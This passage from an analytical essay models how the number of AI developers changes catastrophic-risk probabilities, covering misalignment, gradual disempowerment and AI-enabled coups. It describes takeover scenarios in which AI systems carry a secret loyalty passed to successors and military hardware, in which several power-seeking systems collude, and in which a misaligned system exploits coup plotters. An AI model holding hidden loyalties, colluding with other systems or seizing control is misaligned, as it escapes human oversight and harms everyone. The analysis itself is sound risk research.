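The average number of developers is about five. With E at 20 percent, the average P is 58 percent in the simple race and 78 percent in Gan's main case. With exactly five developers, P is higher, at 68 and 85 percent, because removing developers from a field of five lowers the risk by more than adding the same number raises it. Using the average number of developers in either model therefore overstates the risk.

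Most of that reduction comes from the 20 percent weight on one or two developers. Moving that weight to the three-to-six range would raise the simple-race average to 66 percent and Gan's to 84 percent.

The weights should be based on the number of developers late in the takeoff. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. If a field had five developers for the first fifteen months and two for the last three, its failure probability would be much closer to that of a two-developer field than if each month counted equally.

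### What a small field makes worse

P leaves out the possibility that people use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, who studies how this could happen, guessed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that the United States has about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with around a 2 percent chance of a coup from existing political trends without AI.

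In one of Davidson's scenarios, a chief executive gives the company's AI systems a secret loyalty. The systems do most of the company's AI research, so they can pass the loyalty on to their successors and eventually to military equipment those successors design. Davidson thinks a coup would be much harder with many AI projects, because people at several companies would have to agree to seize power together. He expects extra projects to protect less against misaligned AI, because if one company's training method produces power-seeking AI, the others' methods probably do too. He imagines as many as ten such systems colluding.

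Let S be the chance that people seize power, so that P = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − E)(1 − S). This estimate sets S at 10 percent for three developers, using Davidson's figure, although he didn't tie it to any number of developers. A single developer would be as dangerous as three only if its S reached 76 percent in Gan's main case, 40 percent in the simple race, or 30 percent in Gan's lower case. These thresholds are high, but they assume that a lone developer takes its time. If it worked as fast as three racing developers, any increase in S would make it more dangerous than they are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments.

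The sum also treats a coup and human extinction as equally bad. Most people would consider one worse than the other, and how much worse affects the comparison more than a change of a few points in S. Davidson thinks even ten rulers would be considerably better than one, because they would bring more moral views and have to compromise.

The field could also shrink to one developer by government order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct US government control and suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, might provide the authority. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". Such a project would still have a Chinese rival, so Gan's 53 percent for two developers fits it better than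 his 6 percent for one. It would also give direct control of the strongest AI to the people best placed to misuse it.

D, E and S aren't independent. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily keep it under human control at the same time. That would give a misaligned system its best opportunity, so a higher S also raises D.

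Davidson suggests that a coup could become harder than it is today if companies and governments hand their work to AI systems that obey the law and report suspicious orders to several people. If one of five companies failed to do this, it would face four others with strong AI of their own, a protection that a single project would lack.

Small fields also have fewer independent checks. Suppose each rival has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a hidden flaw in a developer's model. The chance that at least one notices is 83 percent with five rivals, 51 percent with two, and zero with none. These differences would be smaller if rivals had similar blind spots. Outside assessors could replace some of these checks, but the AI Futures Project warns that companies will press them to find low risk, and that an institution able to resist is hard to build. In a single government project, the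 pressure would come from the government, which would probably have appointed the assessors.

Finally, more of the economy would depend on each model. With three equal suppliers, a flaw in one model would reach a third of the market, compared with 5 percent in a field of twenty. If that raised E from 20 to 30 percent, P would be 53 percent in the simple race and 82.5 percent in Gan's main case. Supplier terms could lower E by a similar amount, so it is uncertain whether a small field would raise or lower E. A dominant supplier of AI labour would also gain wealth and political influence, which Davidson regards as another route to a coup.

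### Revising a probability for a many-actor story

Critch's estimate is a good one to revise because he has published probabilities for both dangers. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he put the chance of extinction from a loss of control at around 35 percent. He gave a separate probability that people would gradually hand the economy over to machines that don't need them. One copy of the post puts this at 50 percent, and the figures in another copy, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, imply 55 percent. Critch describes the gradual process as "multipolar, gradual, and effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", so it closely matches E.

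Critch counts the gradual process only in futures without an earlier loss of control. Those are 65 futures out of 100, and a 50 percent probability of the gradual process means it happens in 50 of them, so E is 50/65, or 77 percent. At that value, going from six developers to three lowers P by about 8 percentage points in the simple race and by 1 to 2 in Gan's main case.

A small field could still justify lowering E a little, to the extent that suppliers would use their position. Someone who shares Critch's estimate, and sees a one-in-four chance that the suppliers, or governments acting through them, impose terms that halve E, would lower E from 77 to 67 percent. Critch thinks global coordination is the main thing that could prevent the gradual process, and having fewer suppliers helps mainly by making coordination easier.

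Someone whose probability was based on developers racing one another should instead revise D, and by a larger amount. In the simple race, a reader who had assumed twenty developers and now expects three to six would lower P by 30 points.

The production web would have as many competing companies with five AI suppliers as with twenty, so its probability shouldn't be scaled down in proportion to the number of developers. The small number of developers is also weak evidence against the scenario, since Critch never predicted a large number. Better evidence would come from whether companies that keep people in charge lose their customers in industries that have already automated.

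It is also a mistake to lower D without raising the probability of the gradual process, because more futures would then be exposed to erosion. If better safety work cut Critch's 35 percent to 20, then 80 futures out of 100 would reach the stage where erosion can happen, up from 65. At 77 percent, erosion would happen in about 62 of them, and the total would be about 82 percent. That is 3 or 4 points below the original 85. Keeping the gradual process at 50 percent would give a total of 70 and overstate the gain as 15 points.

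The number of developers in 2026 is also the wrong number to use for the gradual process. Critch expects it to happen mostly between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die in the following decade. By then, the companies in the story may be running on models that are several years old, from developers that have left the frontier or no longer exist.
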